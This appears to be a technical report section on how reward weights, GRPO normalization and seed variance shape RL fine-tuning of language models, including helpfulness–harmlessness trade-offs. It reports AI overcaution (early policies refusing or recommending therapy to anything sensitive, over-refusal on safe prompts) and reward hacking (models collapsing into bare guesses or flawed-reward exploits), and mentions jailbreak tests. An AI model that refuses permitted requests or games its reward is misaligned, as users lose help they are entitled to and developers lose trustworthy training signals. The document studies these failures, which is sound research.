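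In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tested a change very similar to adjusting a reward weight. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. One reward gave a point for the right decision. The other added a bonus of 0.3 if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short, intended to make the reasoning matter more. To test whether it did, they measured how often decisions changed when neutral filler replaced the reasoning, and how often they changed when the model kept only the first half of it. The table shows the difference between these two rates for three runs with each reward.

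| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| With the bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

A developer who compared only the second run from each condition would conclude that the bonus raised dependence on reasoning by 0.18. Comparing only the third runs would lead to the conclusion that it lowered dependence by about 0.05. Across all six runs, the means differ by 0.056 with a standard error of 0.054, so these runs don't show that the bonus had an effect.

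Each of the six results, including the negative one, was statistically significant on its own. Those tests treated the evaluation examples as the sample, so they can show that one trained model depends on its reasoning, but not that the reward caused this. Another run with the same reward might behave differently. Mendi and Bent therefore count training runs, not evaluation examples, when they compare rewards.

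In the Greek study, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The questions were fixed and the temperature was 0, so nearly all of this came from training. The usual error bar on a benchmark score covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put that uncertainty at ±3.4 points for 1,000 questions and describe the variation from training as about twice as large.

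Two of the runs were almost identical and one was far below them, which looks more like an occasional failure than steady variation between runs. The low run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. A standard deviation describes this kind of variation poorly. If one run in ten fails this way, a developer who trains six models has a 53% chance of never seeing the failure.

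### Cases with little variation

Other researchers have repeated their training and found that the runs agreed closely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b five times on synthetic documents about which of two coding styles its graders and users preferred, then measured how often each resulting model used one of those styles. The rates ranged from 82% to 88% at an intermediate checkpoint and from 82% to 86% at the end of training.

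Each rate came from only about 200 to 245 responses, so sampling alone would give a standard deviation of up to 2.5 points. Five identical models could easily have differed by as much as these did, so the results show no sign of variation from training. They probably understate that variation, because each run drew its documents from the same pool and any two runs shared 81–84% of them. The test also covered only one setting, under a recipe that the researchers later changed.

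In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write programs, under rewards with stricter or looser tests. For three of these rewards, they repeated the training with three seeds each. The standard deviation of the pass rate across seeds was about 0.5 points or less at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion.

Some other measurements of the same 32-billion-parameter models varied more. On hard problems, the share of programs that failed because of an error was 49.0% under the strictest reward, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and 37.5% under the loosest of the three rewards, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The 11.5-point gap is large enough to distinguish from that noise, but a 3-point gap would not have been.

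### What separates the cases

Size may matter, since the larger models varied less in the code-writing runs, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Greek study's unstable model has 36 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion per token. Gpt-oss-20b, which gave consistent results, has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion.

The training method explains even less of the variation. *SD-Search* (2026) suggests that supervised fine-tuning generally varies less between seeds than reinforcement learning does, but its standard deviations over five seeds per method are nearly the same, at 0.007 for the supervised method and 0.008 for the other two. The wide ranges for harmfulness and Greek reasoning came from supervised fine-tuning, and the narrow range of pass rates came from reinforcement learning.

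There is better evidence that run-to-run variation depends on the metric, because metrics vary by different amounts within the same set of runs. Across the three runs in the Greek study, accuracy varied by 7.7 points, but the typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, and the reasoning remained in Greek. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse selectively and compared two seeds at matched points in training. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe responses to harmful requests and 8.0 points for over-refusal on XSTest, a benchmark of safe prompts that sound dangerous. This fits the theory, because a refusal rate is most sensitive on prompts that the policy refuses about half the time, and borderline prompts are more likely to be refused that often. Over-refusal therefore needs its own noise estimate, and probably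 more runs than a test of plainly harmful requests.

Run-to-run variation should also grow near a threshold. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when a model will start reward hacking, meaning that it earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. It defines the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses do this. Repeated runs of one recipe can reach the onset at different steps, so the paper predicts a distribution of onset steps. If the onset usually falls between steps 900 and 1,100 and a developer stops all runs at step 1,000, some models will be hacking heavily and others very little. A noise estimate from a stable setting would badly understate this variation near the onset.

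The starting model may also affect run-to-run variation. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for images and text from two starting checkpoints, using three seeds for each. The standard deviation of overall accuracy across seeds was 0.19 points for one checkpoint and 1.08 for the other, and the standard deviation on a single benchmark reached 3.36. With three runs per checkpoint, even the nearly sixfold difference in overall accuracy's standard deviation could be due to chance.

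Developers also have to decide which stages of training to repeat. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) includes three runs that share their first two stages and differ only in the seed of the last one, so their accuracies of 0.692, 0.677 and 0.672 don't cover variation from the whole pipeline. Earlier stages can add a good deal of variation. Across 150 small safety-trained models, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, attributed 49% of the variance in refusal failure rates to the pretraining data, 32% to the base model and 19% to the post-training seed. Repeating the last stage is enough to choose a reward weight for one existing model, but a developer who wants to reuse that weight on the next base model needs repeats that start earlier.

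### How many runs to train

The number of runs depends on the standard deviation between runs, σ, and on the smallest shift worth detecting, Δ. For a comparison of two settings, the usual approximation for the number of runs at each is

$$n\approx\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The first $z$ is 1.96 if the developer accepts a 5% risk of declaring a shift when there is none. The second is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size Δ if it exists. With a standard deviation of 3 points and a shift of 5, the formula gives 2 × 2.8² × 9/25, or about 5.6, which rounds up to six runs per setting.

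The formula treats σ as known, but in practice the developer estimates it from the same few runs. With a correction for this, six runs give only about 74% power and seven give 82%. The next table includes the correction.

| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6 runs per setting | 3 | 2 |
| 3 points | 37 | 7 | 3 |
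| 4.4 points | 77 | 14 | 5 |

The number of seeds needed grows with the square of σ/Δ, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds and Δ is the shift to be detected, so halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that 90% power would require about 11 seeds per setting for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, but they did not have the resources for either.

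Sampling more responses per prompt can reduce σ a little, and it takes less compute than training more runs. Suppose training contributes a standard deviation of 2.5 points and sampling contributes 1.7, for a total of about 3. Sampling ten responses per prompt instead of one lowers the total to about 2.6, and the uncorrected formula then gives five runs instead of six. Even with unlimited sampling, it would still give four.

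A small pilot gives only a very rough estimate of σ. The three Greek runs had a standard deviation of 4.4, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If three pilot runs gave a standard deviation of 3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 19, and the required number of runs per setting anywhere from 2 to more than 200.

Developers can estimate run-to-run variation more precisely by combining the spread within each of several settings. For an estimate of 3, three runs at each of five settings narrow the interval to between 2.1 and 5.3, assuming all five settings are about equally noisy. That assumption is likely to fail if one of them is near a threshold.

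A sweep with one run per setting can also provide a noise estimate if behavior changes smoothly, because the scatter of the results around a fitted line reflects chance. Factorial designs extend this by varying several settings in the same runs. But a single outlying result could come from a threshold or an unlucky seed, and the developer has to repeat the runs on both sides of the apparent jump to find out which.

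### When only one large run is affordable

This many runs is often infeasible for the largest models. One of the 32-billion-parameter runs by Zheng and colleagues used 256 GPUs for about 44 hours, or roughly 11,000 GPU-hours. Seven runs at each of two settings would take about 158,000 GPU-hours.

The usual substitute is to repeat the training on a smaller model. Højmark and colleagues used their five repeats to justify relying on single fine-tunes elsewhere in the study, where the effects were typically between 30 and 60 points. A 4-point band on a smaller model is reasonable support for effects of that size, but weak support for a 5-point effect, because the larger model may be noisier. The code-writing results suggest that small models are noisier than large ones, but they come from only one training recipe and two model sizes.

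Better measurement also makes smaller differences detectable. On a coding benchmark with 164 problems, Wang estimates that a simple comparison can detect a difference between two models only if it is at least about 11 points. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many answers lowers this to 2 to 4 points. Averaging over neighboring checkpoints has a similar effect. In a comparison of two training runs on 500 software tasks, the difference rose from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors when the answers came from five consecutive checkpoints instead of one. But a run's checkpoints all share a training seed, so this method only makes the comparison between those two runs more precise, and a second seed could still reverse the result.

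*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, accepts a single seed when measurements within the run can bound the uncertainty, as with training speed, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy or any claim that a method is stable across runs. Very large effects are easier to accept from a single seed. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow a fictional charter, then replaced 2% of its later fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit. The share of its choices that followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%. That drop is much larger than most differences between seeds, but in the Greek study, a new seed cut the share of true statements that one model labeled correctly from 85% to 17%.

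A single training run is less of a problem when a developer only wants to evaluate one finished model. To measure how often a release candidate refuses safe requests, the developer needs many prompts, several responses to each, and a reliable judge, but not a second training run. Variation between training seeds matters if the developer attributes the result to a new reward weight or expects retraining with the same settings to produce the same behavior.

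## Checking what a reward weight actually does

A reward's effective weight, meaning its real influence on training, can differ widely from the number in the configuration file. The training algorithm adds, centers and rescales the rewards before each update, and these steps can shrink a weight, enlarge it or cancel it. Suppose a developer halves the weight on a brevity reward, trains several models at each setting, and finds that responses are just as short as before. Even with enough repeats to make chance an unlikely explanation, this result doesn't show that response length is insensitive to the effective weight, because the change may hardly have altered the training signal.

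### How GRPO combines rewards

GRPO stands for group-relative policy optimization. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, often 4 to 16. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response $j$:

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},\qquad R_j=\sum_k w_k R_{k,j}.$$

The training algorithm multiplies each of a response's rewards by its weight and adds the results to get a total. It then subtracts the average total for the group of responses to the same prompt, so only differences within the group count, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. The result is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, and larger advantages cause larger changes.

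Dividing by the standard deviation discards information about the size of the reward differences. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the first response earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. Subtracting the mean gives −0.5 and 0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.71 gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. The differences from the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same and the second response gets no more reinforcement for earning both rewards than for earning one.

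The same arithmetic can cancel a weight. If both responses are wrong but one is short enough to earn a length reward with weight $w$, their total rewards are 0 and $w$. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether $w$ is 1 or 0.01.

Wang (2026) encountered this in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, with agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulation. Agents earned 10 points for success and a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt at a task failed, the extra reward could account for most of the spread in reward within the group. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the extra reward. The advantages were about the same size in all three runs, and all three collapsed. The agents predicted their observations almost perfectly, but their final success rates were 1% or less. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation,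 success returned to the level of agents trained without the extra reward.

### How a high-variance reward dominates

When several rewards vary within a group, the one with the largest spread has the most influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the correlation between each reward and the GRPO advantage. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, this correlation equals the standard deviation of the weighted reward divided by the standard deviation of the total. In the paper's simulated example, two rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, and the second reward accounts for 96% of the variance.

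A safety reward that gives 0.9 to almost every response contributes a lot to the total reward but almost nothing to the advantage, because it barely varies within a group.

Ichihara and colleagues also trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the readability score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model returned a simple English sentence instead of a Japanese translation and scored 0.99 for readability.

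Correlated rewards complicate the picture. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out that the variance of the total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the weighted rewards. We can divide that sum into a share for each reward,

$$s_k=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_kR_k,\,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)},$$

and the shares add up to 1. In an example from Hu and colleagues, two rewards are near-duplicates, with a correlation of 0.98, and a third has a much larger spread. The third reward's variance alone makes up 91.1% of the sum. Including its covariances with the other two, its share is 93%, which leaves just over 3% for each of them. If the spreads were equal, the near-duplicates would cause the opposite problem, because together they would act like one reward with twice the weight.

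Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each group counts in the update. It scales every reward equally, so the shares within a group stay the same. Scale and cancellation are therefore separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other.

### An experiment with the length weight

NVIDIA's alternative, GDPO, divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group. It then multiplies the results by the weights, adds them, and rescales the sums across the batch. In the two-response example, the advantages before that last rescaling are ±0.71 when a response earns one reward and ±1.41 when it earns both.

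Liu and colleagues used both methods to train DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on competition mathematics. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned a reward equal to the length weight. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Violations are responses longer than 4,000 tokens.

| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO violations | GDPO accuracy | GDPO violations |
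|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Before this training, the model was 55.4% accurate and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of responses. Cutting the weight from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the violation rate by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points under GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased violations, and the rate was still less than a tenth of what it was before training.

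The smallest differences are almost certainly too small to interpret. The test has 30 problems with 16 sampled responses each, so 0.4 points is about two responses. The researchers also report only one result per weight. The broader finding is more secure, because cutting the weight fourfold barely reduced the 80-point drop in violations.

### Why the easier reward wins

A model can earn the length reward just by stopping sooner, but it has to solve the problem to answer correctly. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model with equal weights, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first.

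A simple calculation shows why a lower weight may not help. Let $p_s$ be the chance of a correct answer within the limit and $p_l$ the chance with a longer response. The short response earns $p_s+w$ on average and the long one earns $p_l$, so writing more pays only if

$$p_l-p_s>w.$$

This is impossible at a weight of 1, and at 0.5 it happens only on problems where the extra length raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Such problems are probably rare, so a developer can lower the weight a long way before many responses change. The calculation leaves out the KL penalty and the normalization, but it fits the flat stretch in the table and the rise at 0.25.

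Normalization can make the problem worse. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified model with two yes-or-no rewards of equal weight, one easier to earn than the other. In this model, average GRPO updates provably converge to the behavior that favors the easier reward, even if the policy starts out favoring the harder one.

They also tested lower weights, using a deliberately flawed extra reward for any negative final answer. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on negative answers, a 4-billion-parameter model still solved 61.6% of problems in at least one of four attempts, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 4.0% and gave negative answers almost every time. The researchers attribute such failures to hard prompts on which no response is correct, where the division cancels the weight.

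In the smaller model, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 on negative answers eventually led to the same collapse, but lower weights delayed it. A developer who stopped the sweep early would have concluded that 0.1 was safe.

### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues then changed the length reward so that a response earned it only if the answer was also correct. A short response now earns $p_s(1+w)$ on average, and a long one still earns $p_l$. Writing more pays if

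$$\frac{p_l}{p_s}>1+w.$$

A short wrong answer earns nothing, so at any weight, the reward no longer favors a quick guess on a problem that the model can solve only with a long response. The change also affects problems that the model sometimes solves within the limit. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time within the limit and 60% of the time with a longer response, the longer response is better at any weight below 0.5. Under the original reward, it was better only at weights below 0.2.

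The conditioned reward gave these results on AIME:

| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO violations | GDPO accuracy | GDPO violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Under GRPO, violations now rose at every step as the weight fell. Under GDPO, nearly all of the increase came as the weight fell from 1.0 to 0.75, although Liu and colleagues describe a steady increase under both methods. There was only one run per weight, so that jump may not be a real threshold.

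At a weight of 1.0, GDPO with the conditioned reward was more accurate than the starting model and exceeded the length limit about a seventh as often. But the original length reward kept violations at 0.2%, so a developer who needs a strict limit may still prefer it.

Li, Woo and colleagues found a similar benefit with a limit of 200 tokens. Trained on correctness alone, their 4-billion-parameter model solved 63.4% of problems within four attempts and wrote 310 tokens on average. Adding an ordinary brevity reward cut the average to 9 tokens, a bare guess, and the success rate to 22.0%. When the brevity reward counted only for correct answers, the model solved 58.1% of problems and averaged 175 tokens.

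Correct answers still need some reward even when they are long. When the researchers rewarded only responses that were both correct and short, the model went back to 9-token guesses. Long correct answers earned nothing, so training did not encourage the model to solve problems first and shorten its solutions later.

The same idea can limit over-refusal without the fixed or adaptive safety weights that other recipes use. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) scores responses to harmless prompts for safety, usefulness and honesty, and bases the reward on the lowest score, so a needless refusal can't earn a high reward just by being safe. Because the scores are continuous, a slightly more useful answer can still earn a higher reward. A rule that rewards only complete success on every goal would not reward such partial improvements.

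### Does separate normalization help?

Results from several studies support normalizing each reward separately. In the translation experiment, GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained Llama model's output to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time when training used Ichihara and colleagues' separate normalization, and 35.6% of the time when it used GRPO. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with five runs per method. Average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, and 30.2% with GRPO. Responses were correctly formatted 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. *LightningRL* (2026) reports that when a model is trained for both accuracy and speed, separate normalization leaves fewer pairs of responses with nearly identical advantages.

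More distinct advantages aren't always better. If the weights express the trade-off the developer wants, two responses with the same total reward should get the same advantage. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that GRPO cannot distinguish such responses, whatever mix of rewards makes up the total. They treat this as a flaw and report better image captions when each reward is normalized separately.

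Other comparisons show little or no benefit. Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards. Average scores for GRPO and GDPO were 25.96 and 25.95 at 0.5 billion parameters, and differed by no more than 0.2 points at 1.5 and 3 billion. The gap was larger only at 7 billion, where GDPO led 48.88 to 47.28. In the brevity test by Li, Woo and colleagues, separate normalization gave a success rate of 21.7%, about the same as GRPO's. The test used equal weights for the two normalized rewards, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from combining separate normalization with a lower brevity weight.

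The training handbook *What Broke & Why* describes four failed attempts to normalize each of a search agent's rewards separately, using a homemade method also called GDPO. None worked as well as using a single summed reward in which good search behavior counted only when the answer was correct. The book attributes the failures to correlations among the rewards, but one run crashed and another ran out of memory, so the cause is uncertain.

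These results suggest that separate normalization corrects differences in scale but not in difficulty. It can also overemphasize a goal that the policy has nearly mastered. If 8 of 16 responses meet the length limit, each response gets a length advantage of about 1 or −1. If 15 meet it, the one long response gets nearly −4. Once all 16 comply, the length reward contributes nothing. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adds a factor for how saturated each reward is, and its method reduces to GDPO when that factor is switched off. Rewards can also conflict after normalization. *GD²PO* (2026) addresses such conflicts, including those between usefulness and harmlessness.

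Removing the division altogether has mixed results too. It rescued Wang's household agents but didn't prevent the collapse into 9-token guesses. In NVIDIA's tool-calling runs, where the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, it left the share of correctly formatted responses at 0%. This is probably because GRPO's division had amplified the signal from groups in which only the format differed, and without it that signal was too weak.

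### A reversed sign in 2019

A reward can also have the right size but the wrong sign. In 2019, OpenAI was training GPT-2 to continue passages of text in a positive tone. People compared the continuations and were told to rate sexually explicit text very low. The model had 774 million parameters, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019).

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a code change that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still favored natural language. The model learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, even when the opening was innocent, and a fluency check would not have caught the problem. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered it after the run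 had finished.

### Checks to run before a sweep

A developer can catch many of these problems before training. The developer first samples a group of responses from the starting model for each of a few hundred prompts and scores them with every reward, then calculates, within each group, the variance of each weighted reward, its correlation with the others and its share $s_k$ of the total variance. Repeating the calculation with the new weights shows whether the planned change is large enough to matter. For example, if two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, doubling the first reward's weight raises its share only from 4% to 14%.

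It also helps to count the groups in which only one reward varies, because GRPO cancels that reward's weight there. The count should be separate for each type of prompt, because a safety reward may account for much of the variation in reward on dangerous requests and almost none on ordinary ones.

These figures change as the policy learns, so the developer has to log them throughout training. Wang recommends tracking an extra reward's share of the spread. A warning rule based on the variance within groups detected three collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. Changes in behavior can also serve as a warning. In the failed search-agent runs in *What Broke & Why*, the number of search steps per task jumped about 15 training steps before the reward fell.

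The variance shares leave out the KL penalty and don't measure how strongly each reward changes the network's parameters. For a closer estimate, the developer can compute the gradient (the proposed change to the parameters) on one batch, separately for each weighted reward and for the KL penalty. Comparing the gradients' sizes and directions shows each term's share of the update and whether two terms push the parameters in opposing directions.

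A developer can check the sign of each reward weight with pairs of responses whose correct order is obvious, such as a useful answer and a needless refusal to the same safe question. Each pair should differ mainly in the quality that one reward measures. When the training code scores the pair, the better response should score higher on that reward after weighting. The KL penalty should lower the objective as the policy moves away from the reference model. These tests take minutes, so a developer can repeat them after every change to the code.

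A short training run on each reward alone shows what that reward encourages. Li, Woo and colleagues trained on each reward for 300 steps and measured how far the policy moved from its starting point. On mathematics, the rewards for brevity and negative answers moved it 2.8 to 23 times as far per token as the reward for correctness did. Reading a few dozen responses from each run would also expose a reward with a reversed sign.

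## Varying the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness

Once a developer has confirmed that a new safety weight reaches the training signal, the next step is to measure how it changes behavior. Helpfulness and harmlessness are a natural pair to start with because the more helpful response to a prompt is often the more harmful one. In an example from *Safe RLHF*, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the more complete and better organized answer is more helpful, but the refusal is less harmful.

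### Why refusing is easy to learn

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic encountered this conflict. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful of two responses, and those trained only on harmlessness comparisons did equally badly at picking the more helpful one.

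Many of the project's early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. On prompts designed to provoke harm, these policies' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the human comparison data, but their helpfulness scores were unremarkable. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness.

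They think harmlessness is the easier goal. To score well on a harmful request, a model only has to recognize it and reply with something like "I can't answer that." A helpful answer requires knowledge and skill that vary from one question to the next.

Their data made the problem worse. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then picked the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid but very little about what a good reply looks like. A better reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it, which the researchers call "hostage negotiation."

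Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the over-caution. This raised the effective weight on helpfulness without changing any reward weight. It could not teach the model to negotiate, so Bai and colleagues planned to collect comparisons in which people choose the best response instead of the worst.

### Fixed weights from 0.01 to 100

*Safe RLHF* collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harm. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on a single overall preference. The paper then trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm, where the cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

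The fixed-weight runs trained policies to maximize $R-\nu C$, where $\nu$ is the weight on harm. The starting model was Alpaca-7B, an early chat model that gave harmful responses to about half of the evaluation prompts. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with Alpaca's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

| Weight on harm | Share of total weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | Helpfulness over-optimized |
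| 0.5 | 33% | Helpfulness over-optimized |
| 1 | 50% | Better balanced, but worse than an adaptive weight |
| 2 | 67% | Better balanced, but worse than an adaptive weight |
| 5 | 83% | Harmlessness over-optimized |
| 10 | 91% | Harmlessness over-optimized |
| 100 | 99% | Harmlessness over-optimized |

The shares assume that the two scores have equal spreads, which may not be true.

This grid is useful for finding the right order of magnitude but too coarse to show the effect of a 5% or 10% change. Its smallest step doubles the weight. Going from 1 to 2 would take about seven successive increases of 10%, or fourteen of 5%.

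If the team used $R-\nu C$ without rescaling it, raising $\nu$ from 1 to 100 changed the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness but also weakened the KL penalty relative to the reward, which could have caused some of the over-optimization at high weights.

### Letting measured harm set the weight

The alternative in *Safe RLHF* is to choose a limit on average harm and let training adjust the weight. The adjustable weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, λ. After each policy update, the algorithm compares the average cost of recent responses with the limit and applies

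$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C-\ell).$$

Here $\bar C$ is a moving average of the cost, $\ell$ is the limit, and α controls how fast λ changes. The weight rises while responses are more harmful than the limit allows and falls once they are less harmful than that.

In the second and third rounds of training, the limit was −3 and α was 0.04. If λ is 1 and the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit, the formula adds 0.08 to ln λ, so λ rises by about 8%. If the average cost is −5, λ falls by about 8%. The size of the step also depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, a cost 2 above the limit raises λ by only 0.8%, so a weight that has shrunk during a safe period grows back slowly.

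The algorithm also divides the combined reward by $1+\lambda$ and keeps the coefficient of the KL terms at β/2, or 0.05 in these runs. Changing λ therefore shifts the balance between helpfulness and harm without weakening the KL penalty.

In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the adaptive weight did better than fixed weights of 1 and 2 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Over three rounds, the share of responses that human reviewers considered harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. That drop can't be attributed to the adaptive weight alone, because the team also added new prompts from people who were trying to get harmful responses from the model.

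With an adaptive weight, the developer chooses the limit instead of λ, and a small change to the limit could matter as much as a small change to a fixed weight. The team lowered the limit from 0 to −3 after the first round, but they changed the data and several other settings at the same time, so comparing the rounds doesn't isolate the limit's effect.

A limit on the average cost also allows some very harmful responses. If 95% of responses have a cost of −5 and 5% are seriously harmful, with a cost of 10, the average is −4.25. This is below a limit of −3, so λ would fall.

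### A fixed weight of 30

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for going back to a fixed weight, with a different penalty. They maximize

$$\bar R-\lambda\,\max(\bar C-\ell,\,0),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average helpfulness reward. The penalty is zero as long as average harm stays within the limit, so there is no reward for becoming safer than that. They prove that the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. For rewards between 0 and 3, a weight of 30 would keep the excess below 0.1. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If they can range from −3 to 3, the required weight doubles to 60.

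This guarantee is still about the average, as the researchers acknowledge, and it holds only at the optimum.

They compared two versions of their method on ordinary prompts and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, nearly half of the previously unsafe responses to jailbreaks became safe. With a fixed weight of 30, every response was safe according to their cost model, but many scored low on helpfulness, including some that would have been safe and useful without the higher weight.

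The fixed weight was at least three times as large as the adaptive weight ever became, so this comparison doesn't show whether the problem was adapting the weight or its smaller size. A run with the weight fixed at 10, or an adaptive run that could reach 30, would help separate the two explanations.

The loss of helpfulness is also a little surprising. In theory, once the weight is large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further should change nothing, because the penalty is zero within the limit. One possible explanation is that training estimates average harm from a batch of responses, so the estimate can exceed the limit by chance even when the policy's true average doesn't. A large weight would then push the policy well below the limit, where this rarely happens.

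Of 120 new jailbreak prompts, the original *Safe RLHF* model responded safely to 22 and the new model to 106. But the new model had also learned from a different cost model. Pandit and colleagues trained all four combinations of cost model and penalty, and human reviewers judged the responses to a random sample of their test prompts.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
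| Original | Adaptive | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Original | Fixed | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adaptive | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the penalty raised the share of safe responses by 6.3 points, and changing only the cost model raised it by 11.3. Changing both raised it by 29.6 points, 12 more than the sum of the separate gains. This interaction is about 21 points for the share of responses that were both safe and helpful. These effects are large, but they seem to rest on one trained model per combination, so run-to-run variation could account for part of them.

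The quality of the original cost model is in dispute. On 1,000 examples from the *Safe RLHF* test data, Pandit and colleagues found that it marked 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe and had an overall accuracy of 58%. The Peking University team reported between 85% and 96% for its cost models. The two groups may have used different versions or cutoffs. If the lower figure is right for a given recipe, raising the weight on harm will also penalize many safe answers, causing over-refusal that no choice of weight can fix.

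### Thresholds for individual requests

All of these results are averages over many prompts, but *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) also shows what happens to single requests as the balance changes. Its method doesn't train the model. As MPT-7B-instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, writes a response, the method takes several likely next tokens, extends each one a short way, and scores the extensions with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. It then keeps the token with the best combination of probability and weighted score. Because the method involves no training or random sampling, differences between responses at different weights can't come from a training seed or chance in sampling.

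The helpfulness and harmlessness weights add up to 1. When asked how to buy stolen goods, the model suggested places to look at harmlessness weights of 0 and 0.25. At 0.5 and above, it replied only that buying stolen goods is illegal. When asked about the benefits of joining a neo-Nazi organization, the model listed benefits at 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and did not decline until the weight reached 0.75.

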